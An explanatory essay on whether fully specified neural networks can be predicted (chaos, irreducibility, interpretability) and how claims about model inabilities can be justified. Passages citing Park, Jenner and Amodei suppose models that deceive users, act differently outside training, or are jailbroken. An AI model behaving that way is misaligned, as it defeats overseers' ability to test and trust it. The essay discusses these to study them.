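# Predicting the Long-Run Behaviour of Trained Neural Networks, and Claims About What Models Cannot Do

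## What it means to know a network completely and still not predict it

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple operations and many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks with billions or even trillions of weights. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and calculate the output for any given input. No one has such complete information about a brain or the atmosphere. Yet the people who train these models mostly find out what a model does by trying it, and they disagree about whether they could predict its behaviour instead. They also disagree about whether anyone can justifiably say that a model is incapable of something.

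### From a function to a process

A network is organized in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights (a matrix) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The new list then goes into the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, since a chain of matrix multiplications is itself a matrix multiplication. Language models also have attention layers, which mix information from different positions in a text.

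A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) stresses that the model's output is a probability for every token that could come next, rather than a single word. TinyLlama, a small open model with 1.1 billion weights in 22 layers, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each pass through it produces 32,000 probabilities.

A language model's weights are set by an algorithm rather than by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random values and have the model predict the next word of existing texts. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. The researchers end up with the training procedure and the final weights, but without an explanation of what the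 weights do. Gyges gives the example, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, that you can't tell from the training code which poem the model will write when a user asks for one.

So far this is only a function, with one text going in and one list of probabilities coming out. It becomes a process when software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop is autoregressive generation. Write x for the prompt, f for the network and yₜ for the token at step t. Then

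zₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

is the list of scores at step t, and yₜ is a token picked according to those scores. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable one, so that no random choice enters. Chatbots commonly draw the token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. But the "random" numbers usually come from an ordinary program, and someone who knows its starting value can repeat the draw. Chance is therefore a side issue, and greedy decoding is a convenient way of setting it aside.

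Many models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and every token of it becomes input for generating the tokens after it. Long-run behaviour is what such a system does after many steps, which may be thousands of tokens, many turns of a conversation or the stages of a long task.

### Determined, computable, foreseen

A process is deterministic if its state at one moment fixes everything that follows. Whether someone can compute its output by running it depends on their equipment. Knowing the output without running the process is a separate ability, and it is what people usually mean by understanding a machine well enough to predict it.

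In 1820, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace linked determinism to predictability. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe at one instant, and would therefore know the future as well as the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes the passage but concludes that, for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Determinism doesn't guarantee that such agents can predict events, and parts of a world without deterministic laws could still be highly predictable. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) credits Henri Poincaré as one of the first to see that Laplace had conflated the two.

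*Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) gives two reasons why prediction fails in a deterministic system, missing information and insufficient computing capacity. Neither need apply when the network and the prompt are known, because the information is complete and the hardware that serves the model is enough to run it. Running a copy beforehand then gives a good forecast of that one reply, but little information about the reply to the next prompt.

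Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered the objection that a machine can never surprise its makers by pointing out that people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find the same gap in neural networks, where knowing all the weights does not obviously enable researchers to predict and control behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, which the paper borrows, researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplication on chips, but they still have to discover the algorithm that the multiplications carry out.

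### Why the arithmetic belongs to the specification

A network is fully specified when an observer knows its architecture, weights and arithmetic, and so can compute its output on any given input. The definition includes arithmetic because a network performs billions of additions and computers round, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

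In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the same prompt and greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The engineers traced such variation to the number of requests that a server processes together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. When they fixed that order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

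In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two common 16-bit number formats on the same hardware, changing nothing else. Between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. Their algebraic explanation is that changing the format slightly shifts every token's score, and the top token changes exactly when another token gains more on it than the original gap between their scores. In TinyLlama's answers to mathematics problems, the median gap was about 0.00001 at the steps where two outputs diverged, and about 5.9 at matched steps in outputs that agreed. After one token changes, the two runs have different inputs and often diverge widely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar divergence in chains of thought when the type or number of processors changes.

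A network can be deterministic and still have the same file of weights compute slightly different functions on two machines, so a forecaster has to know which function is running.

### How much detail, and for how many inputs

Exact prediction means forecasting which tokens or actions a model will produce, while coarse prediction means forecasting only what kind of thing it will do. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-weight model, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. The model produced the same text in both number formats for only 26.2% of problems, yet its two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%. One run would therefore have predicted the other's outcome on nearly every problem, even though it would usually have been wrong about the exact text.

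On 100 school mathematics problems, 19 of the same model's answers changed between right and wrong, while its total score moved only from 27% to 28%. In this case the total could be forecast well, and much better than a single answer, but coarser measures are not always predictable.

Predictions also differ in how many inputs they cover. One run shows what a model does with a known prompt, but testing every prompt of 100 tokens would take more than 10⁴⁵⁰ runs of TinyLlama. Likewise, a single run can settle whether a model will refuse a particular request, but no feasible number of runs can settle whether it will refuse that request however anyone words it. The alternative is to verify the network by proving that it has, or lacks, a stated property on every input in a given set, which is provably hard in the worst case.

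### A worked example: an error that doubles

The best-known obstacle to predicting a deterministic system is sensitivity to small errors, and a one-line rule can produce it. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.1, the sequence runs 0.36, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219 and so on, always staying between 0 and 1. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, studied rules of this family as models of animal populations, where x represents the size of one generation.

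Now suppose the true start was 0.1000000001, an error of 10⁻¹⁰. Each step multiplies a small error by the steepness of the curve at the current point, |4 − 8x|. The first four factors are about 3.2, 1.1, 3.4 and 1.7, and for almost every start their long-run geometric average is exactly 2. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, the error grows as large as the whole range after about 33 steps, and the forecast is then useless. Ten more correct digits extend the forecast by only about 33 steps, so looking 1,000 steps ahead takes about 300 digits.

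The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which two nearby starting points separate. After n steps, a small gap grows to about e^(λn) times its original size. Here the gap doubles on average at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Chaos is bounded, deterministic behaviour in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so a chaotic system has a positive exponent. A positive exponent alone does not make a system chaotic, because the behaviour must also be bounded. Under the rule x → 2x, errors also double at each step, but so does x, so the forecast's relative error stays constant.

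With 2.5 in place of the 4, errors shrink. Starting from 0.1, the sequence runs 0.225, 0.436, 0.615, 0.592, 0.604 and approaches 0.6, as it does from every other start strictly between 0 and 1. Near 0.6 each step halves an error, so the exponent is −0.69. The point 0.6 is an attractor, a set of states (here a single one) that a system moves towards from many different starting points. Someone who knows the attractor can forecast the distant future without knowing where between 0 and 1 the sequence started.

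When the multiplier is set back to 4, the attractor is the entire interval, so knowing it doesn't narrow down where a sequence will be. But almost every sequence spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 13% between 0.4 and 0.6, and these shares hold however far ahead one looks. May thought that practical work called for this kind of "effectively stochastic description of the deterministic dynamics".

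The chaotic rule has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), so one can calculate the millionth value without calculating the earlier ones. The formula doesn't remove the sensitivity to error, because it multiplies any error in θ by 2ⁿ. Sensitivity to error and the lack of a shortcut are separate obstacles to prediction, and a system can have either one alone.

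### What the example shares with a language model

May observed that even when "all the parameters are determined exactly, long term prediction is nevertheless impossible". His reason was that nobody can measure the starting point exactly, whether for an insect population or the weather. A language model's starting point is a prompt, a string of symbols that anyone can copy without error. The usual argument that chaos prevents prediction therefore lacks its main premise when the network is fully specified and the prompt is known.

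Rounding also matters differently in a network than in a weather forecast. If a computer that carries 16 digits applies 4x(1 − x) repeatedly, its results stop tracking the true sequence after about 50 steps, even when it starts from exactly 0.1. In a forecast this is an error, because the atmosphere involves no rounding. In a network the rounded calculation is the behaviour, and a second machine that rounds in the same way will reproduce it for as long as it runs.

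Text also comes in discrete units. Even the smallest difference typically grows under 4x(1 − x), but a shift in the scores under greedy decoding leaves the text unchanged unless it changes the leading token, in which case the difference is large at once. Whether an average rate of separation describes such a system well is an empirical question. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of chaos in models' internal states, but the answer may depend on whether one looks at the tokens or the state. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a small model that feeds back continuous values instead of chosen tokens. Its most probable token repeats a cycle of seven while the underlying state is chaotic.

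The feedback does carry over, and so does the danger of working from an approximation. If a forecaster has the wrong number format, a simplified account of what the network computes, or only a rough idea of the prompt, the forecast can get one token wrong and then diverge from the network's output. Long tasks also bring in new text after the run has begun, such as users' replies, web pages and results from other programs. Iterating 4x(1 − x) involves no such input, and complete knowledge of the weights doesn't include it.

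### Two questions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that how models behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). It is less clear how much of this difficulty is permanent, or how far, and at what level of detail, knowing a network completely lets us predict its behaviour. Even if exact prediction without running the model is hopeless, good coarse predictions may still be possible from the weights, from attractors or from simple statistics of past behaviour.

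The other question is when an inability claim, a claim that a model or class of models cannot do something, is justified. A few such claims are trivially safe, such as the claim that a network cannot output a token that its vocabulary lacks. Most of the interesting ones cover an enormous set of inputs, and one success refutes them, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. The strength of an inability claim therefore depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. The claim must also hold under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it later receives.

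## Two views on whether knowing the weights gives foresight

Chaos gives little reason to think that a fully specified network is unpredictable, because anyone can copy the prompt exactly. People who doubt that knowing the weights gives foresight mostly argue instead that some processes have no shortcuts, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Most of their opponents accept this for the details of a model's behaviour but deny it for coarser facts, such as whether a model will win a game or deceive its users.

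### A simple rule with no known shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram called this lack of shortcuts computational irreducibility. Predicting an irreducible process takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Wolfram considered this a deeper obstacle than chaos because it remains even when someone has all the relevant information.

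Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that produces the next row from the current one. Under Rule 30, if a cell's left neighbour is 0, the cell becomes 1 when it or its right neighbour is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 only when it and its right neighbour are both 0. Starting from a single 1, the rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001 and so on. The middle cells are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, with no visible pattern. A formula gives an idealized planet's position after a million orbits, but Wolfram writes in *Picture This* that for a million steps of Rule 30 we can't expect to do much better than run it.

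Finding the middle cell of row n in this way takes roughly n² cell updates, or about a trillion for row one million. Some other automata do have shortcuts. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) describes one whose middle column is the Thue–Morse sequence, in which term n is 1 exactly when the binary form of n has an odd number of 1s. One million has 20 binary digits, seven of which are 1s, so term one million is 1.

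Nobody has proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut like this. Wolfram offered prizes for three questions about its middle column. One is whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n, which is far less than n². According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a hobby project's website, all three were still open in October 2026.

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. Wolfram infers that a predictor generally can't outdo the system it is predicting. But two methods can reach the same result in very different amounts of time. One of his examples is an automaton whose rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2. Running it to row n takes about n² operations,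 but Wolfram notes that repeated squaring, which gets from 2 to 2¹⁶ in four steps, takes about n(log n)³. He also grants that people normally can't tell whether their method is the most efficient one possible. So the irreducibility of any particular system, including a neural network, is usually a conjecture.

### From automata to trained networks

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, extends the idea to neural networks. In one experiment he used a grid in which each cell could follow either of two rules, with the choice of rules as a crude stand-in for a network's weights. His program switched one randomly chosen cell's rule at a time and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse, until the pattern grown from a single black cell died out after exactly 50 steps. A person could hit this target by assigning the second rule to one cell in the right spot, but the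 random search mostly found tangled arrangements that happened to work. Wolfram concludes that training doesn't build the kind of mechanism an engineer would design, and that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, only "limited pockets of computational reducibility". Yet anyone who knew the target could predict, without simulating any steps, when the pattern would die out.

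Wolfram draws a lesson for safety too. In an interview quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he said that whatever laws or constraints people devise for AI systems, "There will always be an unexpected consequence." That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the consequences will be serious.

Peter S. Park, whose research background is in biology and social science, applied irreducibility to AI safety in a 2022 online essay. He thought that living systems were the best comparison for very large networks. Ecologists have argued that ecosystems are often irreducible, because no one can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter to a species, and because species interact in complicated ways that can create new niches. Park expected the same to apply to an advanced AI system and its environment. Even if someone knew both completely, the most efficient way to predict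 the system's behaviour would be to run it in exactly that environment, not to study its internals. In practice nobody knows the environment completely, so an account of the internals is guaranteed to hold only in the environments where researchers have tested it.

Park takes an example from evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave many descendants, but it gave animals a drive for sex as a proxy for reproduction. Birth control now lets people satisfy that drive without having children. Biologists learned this almost entirely by studying behaviour. They still can't identify the sex drive from a genome, because many genes probably contribute to it and interact with each other and the environment. Park guessed that finding deceptive intent in a network's internals would be at least as hard. He wanted researchers to concentrate on making experiments safe, as biologists do in high-security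 virus laboratories.

He did allow for coarse models built on sound first principles, although he thought their scope would be narrow. One example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species produce equal numbers of males and females. If one sex became rare, its members would have more offspring on average, so selection would favour parents who produced more of it. The prediction is precise, and it requires no knowledge of which genes are involved.

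Park's argument depends only partly on irreducibility, since a trial run would still give a forecast if researchers could copy the environment along with the model. The larger obstacle is that they don't know the future environment, which also limits experiments. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays fixed for more than a million, so a tester who stopped after 200 steps would have had no warning of the change.

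### Terabytes and paragraphs

The size of a model is another reason for doubt. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the weights into such an explanation. If someone could, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

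A summary of a model can keep the main patterns and drop the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that much of a model's complexity handles exceptions, and that risks often arise from them. They also report that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. This suggests that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on every detail of the weights, though the exceptions may depend on more of them.

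Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that if human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program built from hand-written rules that dominated AI in the 1980s. Since expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. This doesn't follow, because expert systems contained only the rules that specialists managed to write down, and rules extracted from a trained network might be far more numerous and better. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This is a firmer basis for pessimism, but it doesn't show how many inputs those are or whether they matter.

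Size and the lack of shortcuts are independent obstacles. Rule 30 fits into eight binary digits, yet no one knows a quick way to compute the middle cell of its millionth row. No short summary can reproduce a table of a trillion random answers, but anyone can look up an entry at once. A coarse question may also have a short answer however big the model is. For example, the answer to whether a model will ever help a user make a certain poison is yes or no, although finding out which may take a great deal of computation.

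Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study networks through patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules. They think this higher level is "often enough to understand or predict" a complex system's behaviour, so they don't consider models unpredictable. Their view is close to that of Park's critics.

### Knowing who will win

Erik Jenner, replying to Park, thought it obvious that nobody could predict an advanced AI system in detail without running it, but he saw no reason why important coarse facts should be hard to find. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, but no one can predict its moves without running it. Jenner then imagined one big network that had learned to play chess by itself. If researchers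 found that it was searching through possible continuations and giving very high values to winning positions, they could make an educated guess that it was a good player before it had played a game.

The example works because many different games end in the same way. When the opponent tries something else, the program changes its own moves and still heads for a win, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the moves. But the example assumes a weaker opponent and fixed rules, whereas Park was worried about surroundings that nobody can describe in advance.

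Another critic objected that Park's argument would also apply to people, yet we can make many useful predictions about someone from their goals, habits, tendencies and knowledge without any access to their brain. Park agreed, and replied that he had meant that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from brain data alone. Both sides now accepted that coarse predictions were possible, and the dispute became whether the weights were a good source for them.

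Behaviour may be a worse source than the weights for some coarse facts about a model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He likened testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer might be useful but is obviously unreliable. There are also a huge number of possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Testers can discover them only by trial, but people who could see inside the model might be able to block them all systematically. Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of such problems. He admitted that this was not yet possible, and bet that it would be within five to ten years.

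Such a scan only has to find internal signs of deceit that are more reliable than the model's answers, not explain the whole network. Amodei thinks every advance in interpretability helps, because it is "not an all-or-nothing matter". His essay mentions cellular automata, snowflakes and economies as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

Jenner had made a related objection to Park's preference for experiments. To see whether a model will turn on its users, researchers must either give it a real chance to do so or fool it into believing it has one. As an alternative, he suggested that they might find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in a training environment, change its result, and watch whether the model starts trying to scam people in a simulation. He called this unrealistically optimistic but didn't see how Park's argument ruled it out.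 Park replied that researchers shouldn't count on being so lucky.

### How far the two sides moved

By the end of the exchange, Park was defending a narrower claim. He remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse interpretability but didn't dismiss it, and he said useful results from mechanistic interpretability would be "slow, not zero". He mainly predicted that this research would not advance fast enough to make very capable systems safe. One critic had already pointed out that an argument about speed is not an argument about irreducibility.

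A former neuroscientist agreed with Park that exact prediction was probably hopeless even with ideal tools. He hoped for something like statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Park welcomed the idea but doubted that networks would average out so neatly, because local interactions between their parts matter too much. The two also disagreed about why the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, had failed. Park blamed irreducibility, while the former neuroscientist suspected ordinary mismanagement and inflated goals. It is hard to decide between these explanations from a single failed project.

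One commenter noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions "guaranteed" to hold in a new environment and sometimes for ones "likely" to. Almost nobody expects guarantees, and the commenter thought that only fundamental physics provides them. Chemists' models do fairly well in unfamiliar conditions, while ecologists' models do badly. Neural networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to reproduce, as in chemistry.

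The same commenter complained that irreducibility takes a matter of degree, how hard a system is to predict, and turns it into a yes or no. Rule 30 itself supports this complaint. The left side of its pattern settles into regular stripes, where single cells are easy to predict, and the border of the striped region moves left by about a quarter of a cell per row. Of the first billion middle cells, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black ones, so the share of black cells is very close to half even though no one has a quick way to find a particular cell. (Nobody has proved that the share stays there, which is the subject of another of the prizes.)

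Another supporter of Park conceded less, arguing that tools that can detect the kinds of deception researchers now have in mind might not help against other dangers. An AI system could cause a disaster through its long interaction with the world, without any deceptive plan for a scan to detect. This worry is also reasonable for Amodei's proposal, because a coarse fact that is easy to obtain is not necessarily the one people most need to know.

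### What would settle it

A proof that the trained models in use are irreducible would rule out predicting their exact outputs without running them. Existing proofs that some questions about networks are undecidable or intractable concern whole classes of networks, and the hard cases may be networks that nobody would ever train. Even a proof about real models would do little to weaken Jenner's position if it covered only their exact outputs. It would also have to show that coarser questions, such as whether a model will ever deceive its users, are hard to answer.

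How well someone can predict a model's behaviour from its weights also depends heavily on whether small differences change the kind of thing the model does or only the details. Park pointed to an automaton in which changing one starting cell can drastically change what follows. Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats gives mixed evidence, since changing the format affected the correctness of mathematics answers much more often than the correctness of programs. A forecaster might therefore predict the same model well on one task and poorly on another.

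The third disagreement, about whether knowledge of the internals carries over to new situations, is probably the hardest to resolve. In another experiment, Wolfram trained a grid of rules to compute a simple function, using only starting rows with a single black cell, and then tried every possible starting row. The most common result was a meaningless blank. The next most common were the function's two main values, 0 and 1, so part of the trained behaviour persisted on inputs unlike those in training. An explanation of a network can also hold only partly in new situations. A chess program that wins by searching will presumably still search in new positions, but an internal signal that accompanies deception in the laboratory might not do so elsewhere. Researchers can check this only in situations they can create, and Park's example of one they couldn't create was a world in which someone has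 broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

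## Two views on whether a model's limits can be stated in advance

People who can't predict exactly what a model will do may still hope to know what it will never do. Some researchers think that how a model is built and trained determines this, so they can state its limits without much testing. Others reply that most such statements rest on a few failed attempts, and that other attempts might succeed. The two sides often misunderstand each other because the same short statement about a model's limits can mean many different things.

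### What an inability claim has to specify

A complete claim of inability has six parts: the model or class of models, the task, what counts as success, what help the model gets, how many attempts it gets, and how long the claim should hold. "Language models cannot plan" includes only the first two, and both are vague. Each of the six parts can be modest or sweeping.

| Part | Modest version | Sweeping version |
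|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, from 2020 | Every network trained to predict text |
| Task | Block-stacking puzzles | Planning of any kind |
| Success | The shortest possible plan | Any plan that works |
| Help | None | Anything short of the answer |
| Attempts | One | A thousand |
| Period | Now | Forever |

Choosing one version of each part gives 64 claims. An afternoon of testing could support the most modest claim, while a single usable travel itinerary refutes the most sweeping. Some people also mean that models produce plans without really planning. That is a claim about the model's internal process, so scoring the plans can't settle it.

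Critics can be wrong even about the first part. In an online essay about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, the writer Gwern Branwen describes how the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for the model's failures through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran an altered version of it. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the altered version had failed, it solved half of them.

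The task that a model supposedly cannot do can be just as hard to define. Andy Masley examines the popular claim that AI "cannot create new knowledge". He asked the chatbot Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Washington's Union Station, and learned that the answer is roughly half a billion. This was a justified true belief that probably nobody had held before, so on a standard definition it was new knowledge. Masley thinks people who make the claim really mean that AI cannot create radically new concepts. He partly agrees, since he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data implied them, but this claim is much narrower and harder to test.

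A claim about whether a model can solve a problem should state how many attempts it gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a problem. Below the lower one, which is tiny, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model solves the problem reliably. Many disputes about what models "can" do concern problems that fall between the two. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably fail on any one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Whether that counts as an ability depends partly on whether anyone can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

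A model can also fail because the test is flawed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test complete if every output that meets the goal passes. An incomplete test can therefore fail a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists such grading problems, ambiguous wording, and chance errors in generation as reasons to treat one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

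With all six parts filled in, the claim says that for every permitted prompt p,

Pr(model M succeeds at task T within n attempts, given p) < δ,

where δ is the chosen threshold. Since nobody can try all the prompts, a defender of the claim needs either an argument that covers them together or a reason to trust a sample.

### Limits that follow from training

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, offer an argument of the first kind. They call the observable side of language, such as sounds, marks or bytes, its form. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means finding i given e. They argue that a system that learns only by predicting text is given many e's but no i's, so nothing in its training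 data could teach it the pairing, and more text would only add more e's.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies from statistical patterns alone. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with a stock phrase such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

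A second example replaces English with the programming language Java. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but the data never shows what any program does with an input. The model then has to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair, and they use the unfairness to show what the training data lacks.

Because the argument depends on that lack, they exclude systems that also learn from data connecting words with something else, such as photographs paired with text. They also grant that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these could conceivably learn what Java means. This is a large concession, since some "pure" text then already contains part of what they say is missing.

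The linguist Noam Chomsky objects that language models learn too much. He holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits them to languages of a certain kind. Languages outside that range are impossible languages. In one example, the position of "not" depends on whether a sentence has an odd or an even number of words. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull assert that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility" and have "ineradicable defects". In the interview *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), Chomsky compares the models to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing between the two.

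This comparison is mainly about what linguists can learn from models. A model that can learn every language doesn't explain why people can learn only some, but it may still be excellent at English. To show that the models' own abilities are defective, Chomsky and colleagues need another premise, that real intelligence consists in explaining what could and could not be the case. They mostly assert this premise without defending it.

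The phrase "with equal facility", however, can be tested. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that five computational linguists altered English text to make a dozen impossible languages, and that language models had more difficulty learning them. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained small models similar to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on ordinary English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English with the odd-or-even rule for negation. The final loss, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on ordinary English. Reversing a sentence neither adds nor removes information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions, and the gap must come from the learner.

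With the negation rule, the models did clearly worse than on ordinary English on a small dataset, but about as well on a second one. LSTMs, an older type of network, showed little difference between any of the languages. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The two sets of experiments are evidence against the claim that GPT-2-style models learn all these languages equally easily, while the LSTMs fit Chomsky's description better. His claim was about machine learning programs in general, which seem too varied for a single answer.

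### Why a failure proves less than a success

The case against blanket claims about what models cannot do starts from a point about software testing. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can be very effective at showing the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A program without bugs must work on every input, and testers try only a few. Dijkstra thought that only a convincing proof of correctness could raise confidence significantly. Similarly, failed attempts to get a model to do a task do not prove that the model cannot do it.

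Gwern applied this to language models in 2020, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". In this view, the test of an ability is whether any prompt works, not whether a particular one does. He compared a careless tester to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a child who dislikes him, since the child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to get a top score by accident. He usually traced GPT-3's mistakes to too little room for text, a bad prompt, the way the software cuts words into tokens, or unlucky random sampling. On one benchmark about word meanings, better prompts raised GPT-3's score from below chance to above 70%.

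Gwern is willing to consider that "language models will never solve X" once he has ruled out these causes. He also gave GPT-3 examples of a parity problem, where the answer is 0 or 1, and found that the probabilities behind its answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned nothing from the examples, whereas a wrong answer alone can hide partial knowledge.

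Philosophers have attacked the arguments from training more directly. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) examines two slogans, that language models "can only predict next-tokens" and that they are "stochastic parrots", which repeat language without understanding it. In Gomes and Shyam's view, next-token prediction is a way to acquire a language and implies nothing about what the learner can then use the language for. The second slogan assumes that knowledge of the world requires direct contact with it, but Newton worked from Kepler's laws, which Kepler inferred from Tycho Brahe's observations, and people know about bacteria and quarks mostly through instruments and reports. If the islanders' messages contain knowledge, the octopus might acquire some of it in the same indirect way.

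This reply removes a reason to believe in a limit but does not show that any model has the ability in question, as Gomes and Shyam say. They also concede that their argument covers only knowledge that can be put into declarative sentences, not know-how such as riding a bicycle. Bender and Koller could answer that people who read about bacteria already understand most of the words in the report, while the octopus starts out understanding none.

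### Competence and performance

Both sides rely on the distinction between performance and competence, which Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms for machines without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic.

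Sceptics about language models mostly point to the first kind of case. Bender and Koller cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a 2018 language model, did surprisingly well. Its score fell to chance after researchers added altered examples that made telltale words useless as clues. So the rule that a success proves an ability needs qualifying. A right answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little, whereas a long program is very unlikely to work by luck.

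Defenders of the models point to the second kind of gap. Millière and Rathkopf complain that psychologists look for both kinds in people, while language model researchers look almost only for undeserved successes. Chomsky himself excuses poor performance in children, saying they know far more of their language than they show. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about double standards and suggests that one remedy may be to count people's errors too, under matched conditions.

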